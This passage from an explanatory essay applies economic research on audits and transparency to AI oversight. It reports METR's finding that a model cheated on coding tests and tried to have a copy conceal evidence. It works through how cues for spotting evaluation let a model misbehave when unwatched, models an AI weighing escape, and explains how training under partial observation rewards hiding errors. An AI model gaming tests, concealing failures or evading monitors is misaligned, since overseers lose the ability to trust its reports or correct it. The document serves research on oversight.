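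The effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first visit.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, because an audit did not guarantee a penalty. The p in the deterrence condition is the chance that the agent suffers the penalty, which can be much lower than the chance of an audit. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most of it was procedural. In 38% of villages, officials had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and in 17% some receipts were missing. Such findings are suspicious but rarely enough for a prosecution, and village officials were rarely prosecuted in any case.

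The auditors read out their results at a public meeting, so the main penalty for officials was embarrassment, and perhaps a lost election. Olken's estimates suggest that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head would face re-election within two years. The experiment did not test observation entirely on its own, because the public reading that came with the promised audits also made detection worse for the officials.

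More audits would achieve little if officials could bribe the auditors. Olken found that the auditors' scores agreed reasonably well with independent scores from his engineers, and that villages with better administrative scores had less money missing. Carlsmith mentions a comparable check for AI monitors that an overseer does not fully trust. The overseer can slip in some deliberately bad outputs and see whether the monitor flags them.

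The auditors did not examine who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Officials may have replaced one form of corruption with another that the audits did not cover. Olken regards the evidence as only suggestive, since an official who fears an audit might also hire relatives because he trusts them to work well.

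Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some of these also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither measure had a statistically significant effect on total missing spending. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the specification, but hardly changed missing materials. Villagers did not seem to know less about materials than about wages, and their suspicions about materials were, if anything, better founded. More likely, workers at the meetings wanted their own wages, while anyone could leave complaints about materials to others.

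Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, changed observation and pay together. In 57 schools randomly chosen from 113 in India, cameras recorded the teacher's attendance every day in photographs stamped with the date and time, and the teacher's salary depended on the number of days attended. Absence was 42% in the comparison schools and 21% in the schools with cameras. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

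An experiment that introduces monitoring and financial incentives together can't show directly which of them worked. Duflo and colleagues modeled how teachers choose between working and staying away, and estimated that teachers respond strongly to the financial incentive. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Monitoring Works*, which is partly justified, since the employer could not have paid for attendance without a reliable record of it. But the estimates suggest that the record would have raised attendance much less without the pay.

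This payment did not do the harm that critics of incentive pay for teachers feared. The cameras recorded only whether teachers were present, so a teacher could have turned up and done nothing. But a teacher has to be in school to teach, so attendance and teaching probably complement each other, as in the first row of the table above.

*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports less comforting evidence from an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. The researchers checked the work for mistakes but did not monitor punctuality or theft. Checking improved the quality of the work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made punctuality substantially worse whether the penalties were harsh or mild. About 10% of the students stole, whether or not their work was checked. The multitask model can explain why students facing harsh penalties would concentrate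 on accuracy and neglect punctuality, but it explains less well why punctuality also fell when the penalties were mild.

### An AI model that cheats on its tests

A programming task for an AI model often has an automatic test of whether the code works. The test measures whether the model passed, but how it passed is much harder to see. The research organisation METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

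METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software for letting a model act step by step. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

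The estimated time horizon depends enormously on how METR treats the cheating it detected:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting it as failure could underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success in all three rows, which could overestimate the model.

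If a developer used the same tests to train a model, training would reinforce whatever cheating escaped detection. Penalizing detected cheating would not change that, and making the reward depend on what a monitor sees creates further problems.

METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI monitored its own internal use of the model extensively, found incidents and told METR about them. METR thinks that the same practices would probably also have revealed more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but also that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

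METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior. The number of detected incidents depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often someone notices. Suppose detected incidents fall from 20 to 5 per thousand tasks. The developer may have reduced misconduct from 40 incidents to 10 while still catching half of them, or misconduct may have stayed at 40 while the share detected fell from a half to an eighth. METR considers the second explanation plausible for future models partly because OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

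### Knowing when someone is watching

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation, though METR did not publish a rate. This matters for incentives because an overseer usually applies rewards and penalties only in the cases it watches, and a model that can identify those cases can behave well only in them.

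The recognition does not have to be very reliable. Return to the clerk's numbers, where misconduct gains 5 and detection costs 40, and suppose that the overseer watches 20% of cases at random. That is above the 1/8 threshold, so an agent that cannot tell the cases apart will behave. Now suppose that some cue, such as an artificial-looking file name, appears in 90% of the watched cases and 10% of the others. When the cue is absent, the chance that someone is watching is

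(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

The agent can misbehave whenever the cue is absent, which is 74% of the time. The overseer will catch it in only 2.7% of those cases, so the expected penalty is about 1.1, well below the gain of 5. To deter the agent without removing the cue, the overseer would have to watch more than 56% of all cases. If the overseer watches only the original 20%, even a cue that is right just 64% of the time, in watched and unwatched cases alike, is enough to make misbehavior worthwhile when the cue is absent.

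This calculation assumes an agent that weighs penalties before it acts, but evaluation awareness causes problems in training even if the model does not weigh penalties. If the developer rewards the model only in tests it can recognise, training does not favour a model that is honest everywhere over one that is honest only in tests, however large the reward.

An overseer can try to remove the cues, or it can monitor real use as well as tests. METR credits OpenAI for monitoring its internal use, but warns that developers must ensure further training doesn't just teach models to evade the monitoring. METR says an outside evaluator can't establish this with ordinary pre-release tests, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

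### Offering AI systems something to lose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed incentives as a way of controlling advanced AI systems in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Penalties have little effect on an agent with nothing to lose, and it is unclear what an AI system has to lose. One response, later proposed by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, is to give AI systems some legal rights, including the right to make contracts and hold property, so that they have more to gain from cooperating with people than from conflict.

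Carlsmith describes the choice that such proposals are meant to influence. On his account, an AI system goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. The appeal of the rogue option depends on the chance of success, how much the system wants the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain it, and how bad failure would be for it. An overseer can make the rogue option worse by adding guards and bars. The overseer can also make the non-rogue option better, which Carlsmith calls rewarding cooperation and others call making deals with AIs.

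Suppose a successful escape is worth 100 to a system, a failed one is worth −10, and continued cooperation is worth 0. A system with a 20% chance of success expects 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12 from trying, so it tries. If the overseer relies on security alone, it has to reduce the chance of success below about 9%. If it makes cooperation worth 15, it can tolerate a chance of up to about 23%. Rewarding cooperation can therefore make up for imperfect security, and the reward can be smaller when security is better.

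This works only if the system wants something the overseer can supply. A model with modest aims, such as a fixed amount of computing time for its own use, might be easy to satisfy. A model that wanted as much of something as possible might value a successful escape at 10,000 instead of 100. At the same 20% chance of success, the expected value of attempting escape would be 1,992, and the overseer may have nothing comparable to offer. A model may also have no stable goals to bargain over. Training reward can't replace such an offer, because the model doesn't necessarily want it.

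The model also has to believe the promise. It would usually have to cooperate first and receive its reward later, from a company that could retrain or delete it in the meantime and that it cannot sue. Legal rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose would address part of this problem, and a developer could try to build a reputation by keeping its promises to earlier models. But developers also test models with invented situations, and a model that is good at recognising tests may well conclude that a generous offer is another test.

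Finally, the overseer needs to verify that the model has kept its side of the deal. Under an agreement not to sabotage anything, a model whose sabotage goes unnoticed earns as much as an honest one. The overseer can more easily pay for something that people can check once they have it, such as a report of a security flaw that engineers can reproduce. This still leaves the multitask problem, because a model that earns a fixed payment for every flaw it reports also has a reason to plant flaws.

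## When observing actions makes an agent perform worse

Holmstrom's result that extra information never hurts assumes that the overseer can commit to a pay rule. Many experts work without one. A fund manager or senior official may receive a fixed salary and work mainly for the next appointment, which depends on how able the overseer thinks he is. Economists call this motive career concerns. The overseer can't credibly promise to ignore what she has seen him do when she judges his ability. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) showed that such an expert can make worse decisions when the overseer sees his actions as well as their results.

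### An expert who wants to look able

Prat's example has two equally likely states, and ability helps in recognising only one of them. Suppose a fund manager must buy or sell a company's shares, which will then rise or fall. He is right if he buys before a rise or sells before a fall. Half of all managers are able, but neither the manager nor his client, the overseer, knows whether he is able.

Before he trades, the manager gets a private signal, "rise" or "fall". An able manager always gets "rise" when the shares are going to rise, but when they are going to fall his signal is a coin toss. An unable manager's signal is always a coin toss.

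The signal is still worth following. After "rise", the shares rise with probability 3/5, and after "fall", they fall with probability 2/3. A manager who always follows his signal is right with probability 5/8.

Suppose first that the client sees only whether the manager was right, and expects him to follow his signal. By Bayes' rule, the client then puts the chance that the manager is able at 3/5 if he was right and 1/3 if he was wrong. (Prat's manuscript prints 2/5 instead of 1/3, but the argument works with either.) The manager looks better when he is right, so he does follow his signal.

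Now suppose the client also sees whether he bought or sold. If she still expects him to follow his signal, these are her beliefs about the chance that he is able:

| | Shares rise | Shares fall |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bought | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Manager sold | 0 | 1/2 |

A manager who sold before a rise must lack ability, because an able one would have received the signal "rise". If the shares fall, the client learns nothing about the manager's ability, because both kinds of manager were equally likely to have bought or sold. So a manager who buys never looks worse than one who sells, and looks better if the shares rise.

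A manager whose signal is "fall" can work out that if he sells, the client will on average put the chance that he is able at 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. If he buys, the average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9. He therefore buys shares that he expects to fall.

A rational client would recognize this and stop treating a purchase as a sign of ability. Her original expectation that he follows his signal would then be wrong. Prat proves that there is no stable outcome in which the trade depends even partly on the signal. Every manager makes the same trade whatever his signal, and is right half the time.

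When the client sees the trade, the decision is right with probability 1/2 instead of 5/8, and she learns nothing about the manager, so her belief that he is able stays at 1/2. When she saw only results, she could keep a manager who had been right and replace one who had been wrong with a newcomer. Her next manager would then be able with probability 5/8 × 3/5 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 9/16, instead of 1/2 when she sees the trade.

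A large enough bonus for being right would solve the problem. If going from "certainly unable" to "certainly able" in the client's eyes is worth 1 to the manager, a bonus worth 2/3 is enough to make him sell when his signal is "fall". Prat's model excludes such payments, so it doesn't contradict Holmstrom's.

### When the result holds

Observing the action does harm in Prat's model when one signal is much better news about the expert's ability than the other. Let D1 be how much more often an able expert recognises state 1 than an unable one does, and D0 the same difference for state 0. Suppose that a signal of 1 is the better news. The expert follows his signal under observation if and only if

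D0/D1 ≥ [p/(1 − p)] × [P(signal 1 | state 0) / P(signal 1 | state 1)]

where p is the probability of state 1. In the example, state 1 is a rise, and D0 is zero because able managers are no better than others at recognising a fall. The left side is therefore 0 and the right side 2/3.

In a version of the example where able managers also recognise some falls, the condition holds if they recognise at least 3/4 of them. The client should then watch the trades, because the manager decides just as well when watched and she learns more about him. If able managers recognise less than 3/4 of falls, she does better not to see the trades.

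However, a client will find it hard to keep a promise not to check what her manager did. Once he has traded, she always gains by checking, and Prat finds that she gains most in the cases where expecting a check does the most harm. She may therefore need a practical barrier that keeps her from checking. Prat mentions that American mutual funds at the time had to disclose their holdings only every six months, and that the industry resisted more frequent disclosure.

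Observing even some of an agent's actions can be enough to make the agent perform worse. If the client in the original example always learns the result and sees the trade in a random share of cases, the manager always follows his signal only if that share is at most 2/7. If she learns the result only half the time, the limit falls to 2/13, because a manager who buys against his signal is less likely to be found out. Prat proves in general that an overseer who sees more of the consequences can see more of the actions without making the agent perform worse. He points out that more than thirty countries with open-government codes all permit some secrecy while a decision is still in progress.

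His field evidence is thin. Pension funds in the United States performed worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors watched pension fund managers more closely and discussed strategy with them. That fits the model, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways.

### When seeing the consequences hurts

In Prat's model, seeing the result helps because an expert who wants to be right makes the decision the overseer wants. Fox and Van Weelden (2012) show in *Costly transparency* that this depends on both kinds of error being equally harmful.

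Suppose an inspector has to decide whether to close a bridge. Most bridges are sound, and this one still has a 60% chance of being sound after he notices a worrying crack. Closing a sound bridge is a loss of 1, and leaving an unsound one open is a loss of 10. The expected loss is therefore 0.6 if he closes it and 4 if he leaves it open. But if the owner will later learn whether the bridge was sound, and will think better of the inspector for being right, the inspector has a reason to leave it open, because it is probably sound.

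Fox and Van Weelden also find that when one state is sufficiently likely from the start, the overseer should observe either the action or its consequences, but not both. If she gains at all from seeing the consequences, she does better without seeing the action.

### Threats that better information weakens

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, considers an overseer who becomes too forgiving when she has better information. Suppose half of all suppliers are able. An able supplier delivers late 10% of the time if it takes care and 50% of the time if it doesn't, and an unable one is late 90% of the time. A firm that sees only a late delivery will conclude that the supplier is probably unable and replace it. An able supplier therefore takes care, because carelessness would raise its risk of losing the contract from 10% to 50%.

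If the firm can cheaply find out whether a supplier is able, it will keep an able one even after a late delivery, because a replacement would probably be worse. Able suppliers know this, so they have no reason to take care. The firm could threaten to replace them anyway, but they would not believe it. In Crémer's framework, better information makes it harder for the overseer to commit to not renegotiating.

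Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, finds the opposite danger, that an overseer becomes too harsh. An employer privately observes signs of a worker's effort and reports "pass" or "fail", which nobody else can check. She can't promise a bonus for good work, because she could always claim not to have seen any. The best contract therefore pays a constant salary and dismisses the worker with some probability after a "fail".

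Zhu distinguishes between two ways in which a sign can be informative. Its statistical power depends on the ratio between the chance of a bad reading when the worker shirks and the chance when he works. Its incentive power depends on the difference between them. The table shows two invented signs, for a worker whose effort costs him 1:

| Sign | Bad reading if he shirks | Bad reading if he works | Penalty needed to make him work | Average penalty if he works |
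|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious accident | 10% | 1% | 11.1 | 0.11 |
| A poor impression | 60% | 45% | 6.7 | 3.0 |

Accidents are the better evidence of shirking, and punishing them rarely hurts a worker who is doing his job. Impressions are poor evidence, but the same penalty encourages more effort when it is tied to impressions than when it is tied to accidents.

An employer who sees both, and wants as much effort as possible today, will fail the worker after either one. This raises the difference in failure rates between shirking and working from 9 percentage points to about 18, but a worker who does his job now fails 46% of the time instead of 1%. Both sides foresee this when they write the contract, so they reduce the penalty for failing. In Zhu's main example, the employer adds a constant stream of weak signals to a record of rare but informative events, and the best contract then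 has no penalty. The worker makes no effort, and the employer would have been better off without the extra information.

Zhu's remedy is for the employer to check accumulated output at intervals long enough for the evidence to become reliable but short enough that the threat of dismissal still matters to the worker. The result depends on how much self-restraint one thinks an employer can have. In other models of private monitoring, better information never makes things worse. Zhu attributes the difference to his stricter definition of a credible report, which rules out employer commitments he considers implausible.

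### Paying for actions when the agent knows better

An overseer who can observe actions may also be tempted to pay for the wrong thing. Suppose a gardener looks after two plots. On any given day, an hour's work produces three crates of vegetables in one plot and one crate in the other, and only the gardener can tell which plot is better that day. The owner can see how many hours he spends in each, but if she orders him to divide his time equally, he averages two crates an hour instead of the three he could produce in the better plot.

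The owner could pay by the hour and let the worker choose a plot, but then he has no reason to pick the better one. If one plot is hot, and he dislikes working there as much as losing half a crate an hour, he will avoid it even when it is more productive. Giving him a quarter of the harvest would be enough to change his mind, since the better plot yields two more crates an hour. The owner can pay the rest of his income as an hourly wage, so he does not bear all the risk of a bad harvest.

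The economist Michael Raith analysed agents with this sort of knowledge and concluded that the best contract generally rewards both actions and output. Observing the gardener's hours does harm only when it replaces paying him by results.

### Workers behind a curtain

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a mobile phone factory in southern China that employed 14,000 people and where managers could see across whole floors. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were. The students found that workers hid things from management, including improvements to the way they worked.

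Bernstein then returned to run an experiment. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but when engineers hung a curtain between two lines, a worker remarked that the workers could be much more productive if curtains surrounded the whole line, so he tested her idea instead. For five months, curtains enclosed two randomly chosen lines, each with a day shift and a night shift, while 28 other line-shifts continued as before. Management could still see every line's hourly output and defects.

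| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216 | 240 |
| Other lines | 219 | 218 |

Bernstein estimates that the effect was about 15 to 25 extra units an hour, or roughly 7% to 12%, depending on the analysis. Output also rose on the night shift, whose workers believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. This is evidence against the explanation that workers produced more because they knew researchers were studying them, as sometimes happens.

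In interviews, workers gave three reasons for the improvement and thought each contributed about equally. They could make small adjustments when a problem arose, try new ideas before explaining them to managers, and avoid interruptions without wasting effort on hiding what they were doing. Under observation, a worker who broke from the official procedure to fix a problem risked having supervisors blame the problem on the change. One line had to wait two hours for the right engineer to authorise a repair. Behind the curtain, people moved between tasks to clear bottlenecks, and many had learned their neighbours' jobs.

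These workers seem to have feared blame more than a reputation for low ability. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2023), in *The wrong kind of information*, describe a similar problem for doctors, who base treatment on test results and their own examination of the patient. If the treatment fails, a court sees only the test results. A well-intentioned doctor who fears punishment may therefore rely too much on the tests and ignore something useful he noticed himself.

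The curtain experiment is unusually close to Prat's comparison, because management could no longer see the workers' actions but could still see the results. But it covered only two physical lines in a single factory, and the workers there were hiding good ideas. Where workers mostly hide theft or carelessness, a curtain could easily have the opposite effect.

### Restrictions that look like distrust

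Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether people do less for an overseer who restricts them. In their laboratory game, the overseer could require a minimum level of performance before the agent chose how much to do. Most agents did less when the overseer imposed a minimum than when she left them free, and many of those who reacted badly said they took the restriction as a sign of distrust. Control could still raise the overseer's earnings, because a minimum forces agents who would otherwise do almost nothing to do more. If the minimum is strict enough, this gain can make up for the reduced effort of the others.

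The size of this effect is in doubt. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the versions of the game with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 participants in all. The results largely conflicted with the original, and the hidden costs were mostly small. Other experimenters have reproduced the effect among people with an informal agreement, but found that it disappeared when the minimum also bound the overseer. The game also tests restriction more than observation, so it gives only indirect evidence that people work less when watched.

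### Which of these problems an AI agent could have

Prat's manager cares what his client thinks of him. A model can end up making the same bad decisions without caring about anything of the kind, if its developer selects it for looking able. Suppose the developer compares two versions of a model on the share-trading task. One follows its signal and the other always buys. Raters score each trade by how able the trader looks, using the beliefs in the table of trades above. The version that follows its signal scores 1/2 on average, and the version that always buys scores 7/12, so the developer keeps the one that is right less often. Raters who noticed that it always buys would stop giving it credit, but a rater who sees one trade at a time may never notice. (A related problem in RLHF is overjustification, in which a model accepts a real cost to make its work look better.)

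Scoring only the results would reverse the ranking, giving 5/8 to the version that follows its signal and 1/2 to the other. A developer can do this more easily than a fund manager's client can, because a training program can record every action and still leave it out of the score. But if people read those records when they decide which version to release, the incentive not to follow the signal returns.

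The problem also disappears if the overseer can see the manager's private signal. The manager's reputation then depends on the signal and on how the shares performed, so he gains nothing by trading against the signal. In Prat's example, the harm comes from seeing the action without the reason for it, and an overseer can fix this by seeing either less or more. For an AI model, seeing more would mean finding out what the model had actually concluded. Its written reasoning is not necessarily enough, because raters can reward a model for reasoning that looks competent, just as an overseer can reward a manager for a trade that looks competent.

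The other problems make different demands on the agent:

| Problem | What the agent must be like | Can selection on appearances produce it? | What if the overseer sees and understands the agent's private information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring unequal costs (Fox and Van Weelden) | Wants to be seen to be right | Yes, if the score counts all errors equally | The overseer can judge the decision by its expected cost |
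| Empty threats (Crémer) | Foresees the threat and has something to lose | No | Knowing the agent's ability causes the problem, but verifying its effort would solve it |
| Excessive punishment (Zhu) | Fears dismissal | No, if the scoring rule is fixed | It disappears if the information reveals effort |
| Unused knowledge (Raith) | Knows something the overseer does not | Yes, if training rewards prescribed steps | The overseer can specify the right action |
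| Hidden improvements (Bernstein) | Fears blame for unusual conduct | Partly: selection can discourage such conduct | It disappears if supervisors accept the reason |
| Resentment (Kosfeld and Falk) | Minds being distrusted | No | It remains |

The problems Crémer and Zhu describe matter least during training, because training does not work through threats. They could matter more after release, if a model understood and cared that its developer might withdraw it.

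The resentment explanation is the hardest to apply to AI systems. A model trained on human writing might imitate a resentful employee, but experiments on people cannot show whether it would.

The problems Raith and Bernstein describe can arise even when an agent feels no resentment and has no concern for its reputation. Suppose a programming model's activations contain the information that the usual fix for a bug will break another part of the system. If reviewers don't know this and give the usual fix higher marks, training will teach the model to make that fix anyway. Tests that run the whole system would reward a better fix, if they cover the part that the usual fix breaks.

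## Training on feedback from an overseer who sees only part of the state

A reviewer who marks a programming model's work usually sees the finished fix and perhaps a log, but not everything the model did along the way. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF produces when the evaluator, a person who compares examples of the model's behaviour on the overseer's behalf, has only a partial view like this. Their theory starts from the case where the evaluator sees everything.

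### What comparisons reveal under full observation

Call one attempt at a task, from the first state to the last, a run, τ. Each state carries a reward, and the return G(τ) is the total reward along the run. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The same policy can produce different runs because chance also affects what happens, so the overseer wants the policy with the highest average return:

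J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Nobody can write down G for a task of any complexity, so RLHF infers it from comparisons. The standard assumption is that an evaluator who sees two runs prefers τ to τ′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(τ) − G(τ′))))

where a larger β means a more consistent evaluator. Evaluators usually pick the better run and make more mistakes when the two are close. With β = 1, they pick a run that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and a run that is better by 3 about 95% of the time.

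The formula can also be used to infer returns from evaluators' choices. If they choose the first run 73% of the time, its return must be higher by 1. Enough comparisons therefore reveal the difference in return between any two runs. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that comparisons determine G up to a constant added to every run, which doesn't affect which policy is best. So if the evaluators see everything, choose as the formula assumes and make unlimited comparisons, the training program has enough information to find the best policy.

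### Scoring how good a run looks

Suppose the evaluator sees only an observation o = O(τ) of each run τ, such as a log. They form a belief B(τ′|o), the probability they assign to run τ′ having produced o. Of two observations, they prefer the one with the higher expected return under this belief.

An ordinary training program makes no allowance for this and treats the comparisons as if the evaluator had seen the runs themselves. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and observations that contain no randomness, it infers the wrong return function:

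G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′|O(τ)) · G(τ′)

where the sum is over all runs τ′. Training then looks for the policy that maximises the average of this quantity,

J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(τ)]

which measures how good the policy's runs look to the evaluator. Suppose that a log doesn't mention a certain step. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the model skipped the step, which would make the run worth 1, and that the model tried, failed and concealed the failure, which would make it worth −5. The run then scores −2 whichever of the two happened.

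In this theory, the evaluator's belief stays the same as the policy changes. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average, so J_obs would equal J. This evaluator could calculate the policy's average return directly, without looking at any logs. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. People who rate individual logs do not know how the latest round of training has changed the model's behavior, just as the raters who see one share trade at a time never find out that the trader always buys.

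### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error and the underestimation error of a run as

E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ))

and write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages over the runs that a policy produces. They then define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which is normally the one that is truly best.

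A policy shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more than they overestimate the reference policy, and it also looks better to them. It is enough that training on J_obs favours behaviour that leads evaluators to overestimate the policy; the definition does not require an intention to deceive.

A policy shows overjustification if it is worse than the reference policy but evaluators underestimate it less. This failure is less obvious because giving people accurate information is normally good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student spends the full hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but the project suffers.

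The paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, is that at least one of the two failures must appear whenever partial observation leads training to a worse policy, assuming the state fully determines the observation. More precisely, if a policy π* is truly best but does not maximise J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but is not truly best, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

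The proof is short. For every run, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Compared with π*, the policy π_obs looks better and is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must be larger too, which means that

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket is therefore positive. If the first is positive, evaluators overestimate π_obs more than π*. Since π_obs also looks better to them, this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, evaluators underestimate π_obs less than π*. Since π_obs is actually worse, this is overjustification.

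*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. A worse policy can be rated above a better one only if the evaluators' errors favour it by at least the difference in true return.

Partial observation can still be harmless under the theorem. Two runs that look identical cause no error if they are worth the same. Evaluators can also overestimate a policy that is still the best available, and Lang and colleagues construct an example of this. The result applies whether or not RLHF uses a separate reward model, so it also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without one.

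### Installing software while the user reads the log

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. The assistant first installs a driver for an Nvidia graphics chip, which is worth 1 to the user. It then decides whether to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the chip. A working installation adds 10 to that value, and a failed one subtracts 5.

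The evaluator sees only a log. By adding a few characters to its command, the assistant can discard any error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. The user minds a concealed failure more than a visible one, by an amount r. These are the possible runs once the driver is in place:

| What happens next | Log entry about CUDA | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stops | None | 1 |
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 |
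| CUDA fails and the log records it | Error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the assistant discards the error | None | −4 − r |

The first and last runs leave the same log. Let h be the probability that an evaluator who sees no entry about CUDA gives to a concealed failure. Both runs then score

(1 − h) · 1 + h · (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

Discarding errors makes no difference if the installation succeeds. If it fails, the run scores −4 with an error in the log and 1 − h(5 + r) without one. Training therefore prefers discarding errors to logging them whenever

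h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so concealment benefits the agent unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a concealed failure. If the user minds concealment more, with r = 5, the evaluator only needs to be more than 50% sure.

The policy that training should have found depends on p, the chance that the installation succeeds. Attempting it with normal logging is worth 15p − 4 on average, and stopping is worth 1, so the assistant should try if p is above 1/3. The table shows two cases, both with r = 1. The "true" columns give J, and the "apparent" columns give J_obs.

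| Policy after installing the driver | True, p = 0.5 | Apparent, h = 0.5 | True, p = 0.1 | Apparent, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, an honest attempt is the best policy, but an attempt that discards errors looks better to the evaluator. The attempt that discards errors fails half the time, and the evaluator then values the run at −2 when it is worth −5. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for the honest attempt, so discarding errors is deceptive inflation.

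In the second case, the installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But this evaluator is so suspicious that it rates a log with no entry about CUDA below one that shows a failure. Training therefore selects the honest attempt, whose only advantage over stopping is that it shows the assistant has nothing to hide. Stopping has an underestimation error of 5.4 and the honest attempt has none, so this is overjustification.

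A more suspicious evaluator is therefore a good remedy only if the task is worth attempting. When p is between 0 and 1/3, ordinary RLHF doesn't reach the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. An attempt that discards errors leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better-looking one if it succeeds. Such attempts therefore always score higher on average than stopping, no matter how much damage the hidden failures do.

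Evaluators cannot always solve the problem by choosing their answers strategically. Suppose that a model can do nothing, write a fake report or do real research for a report. Research is the best choice, but it occasionally produces no report, and the evaluator cannot tell a real report from a fake one. If the evaluator's answers favour reports, training selects faking, because faking always produces a report. If they favour no report, training selects doing nothing. Lang and colleagues use an abstract example with this structure to show that sometimes no pattern of answers leads to the best policy.

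In the second example, the assistant has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a numerical library. The default log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The reward is 5 for a success and −1 for a failure. The assistant can also turn on detailed logging, which lets the user confirm that the installation worked but lowers the reward by r because the log becomes long and tedious.

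With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the default installation is best. But if the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, training selects stopping, because the assistant gets credit for an installation it never attempted. Below 30%, training selects detailed logging. Stopping counts as both failures, although "overjustification" is an odd term for it. The default installation sometimes succeeds without getting full credit, and an assistant that does nothing avoids being underestimated.

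Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training on simulated evaluators with different beliefs and different values of r. The policy changed exactly where the formula predicts for CUDA, and with four exceptions for NumPy.

### What remains unknown when the belief is known

Part of the problem comes from training as if the evaluator saw the full run. If the training program were given the evaluator's exact belief B, it could search for a return function that explains the comparisons under that belief. A silent log would then no longer count as evidence of good behaviour.

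More than one return function may fit, however. Treat B as a matrix that converts the returns of all runs into the expected returns of all observations. If adding some function G′ to the true returns leaves all those expectations unchanged, evaluators would give exactly the same answers with or without G′. Mathematicians call the set of all such functions the kernel of B, or ker B. Not every function in it is a possible error, because a return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states. If Γ is the matrix that adds up these rewards along each run, the possible return functions form its image, im Γ. Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the return, up to a constant and a member of

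ker B ∩ im Γ

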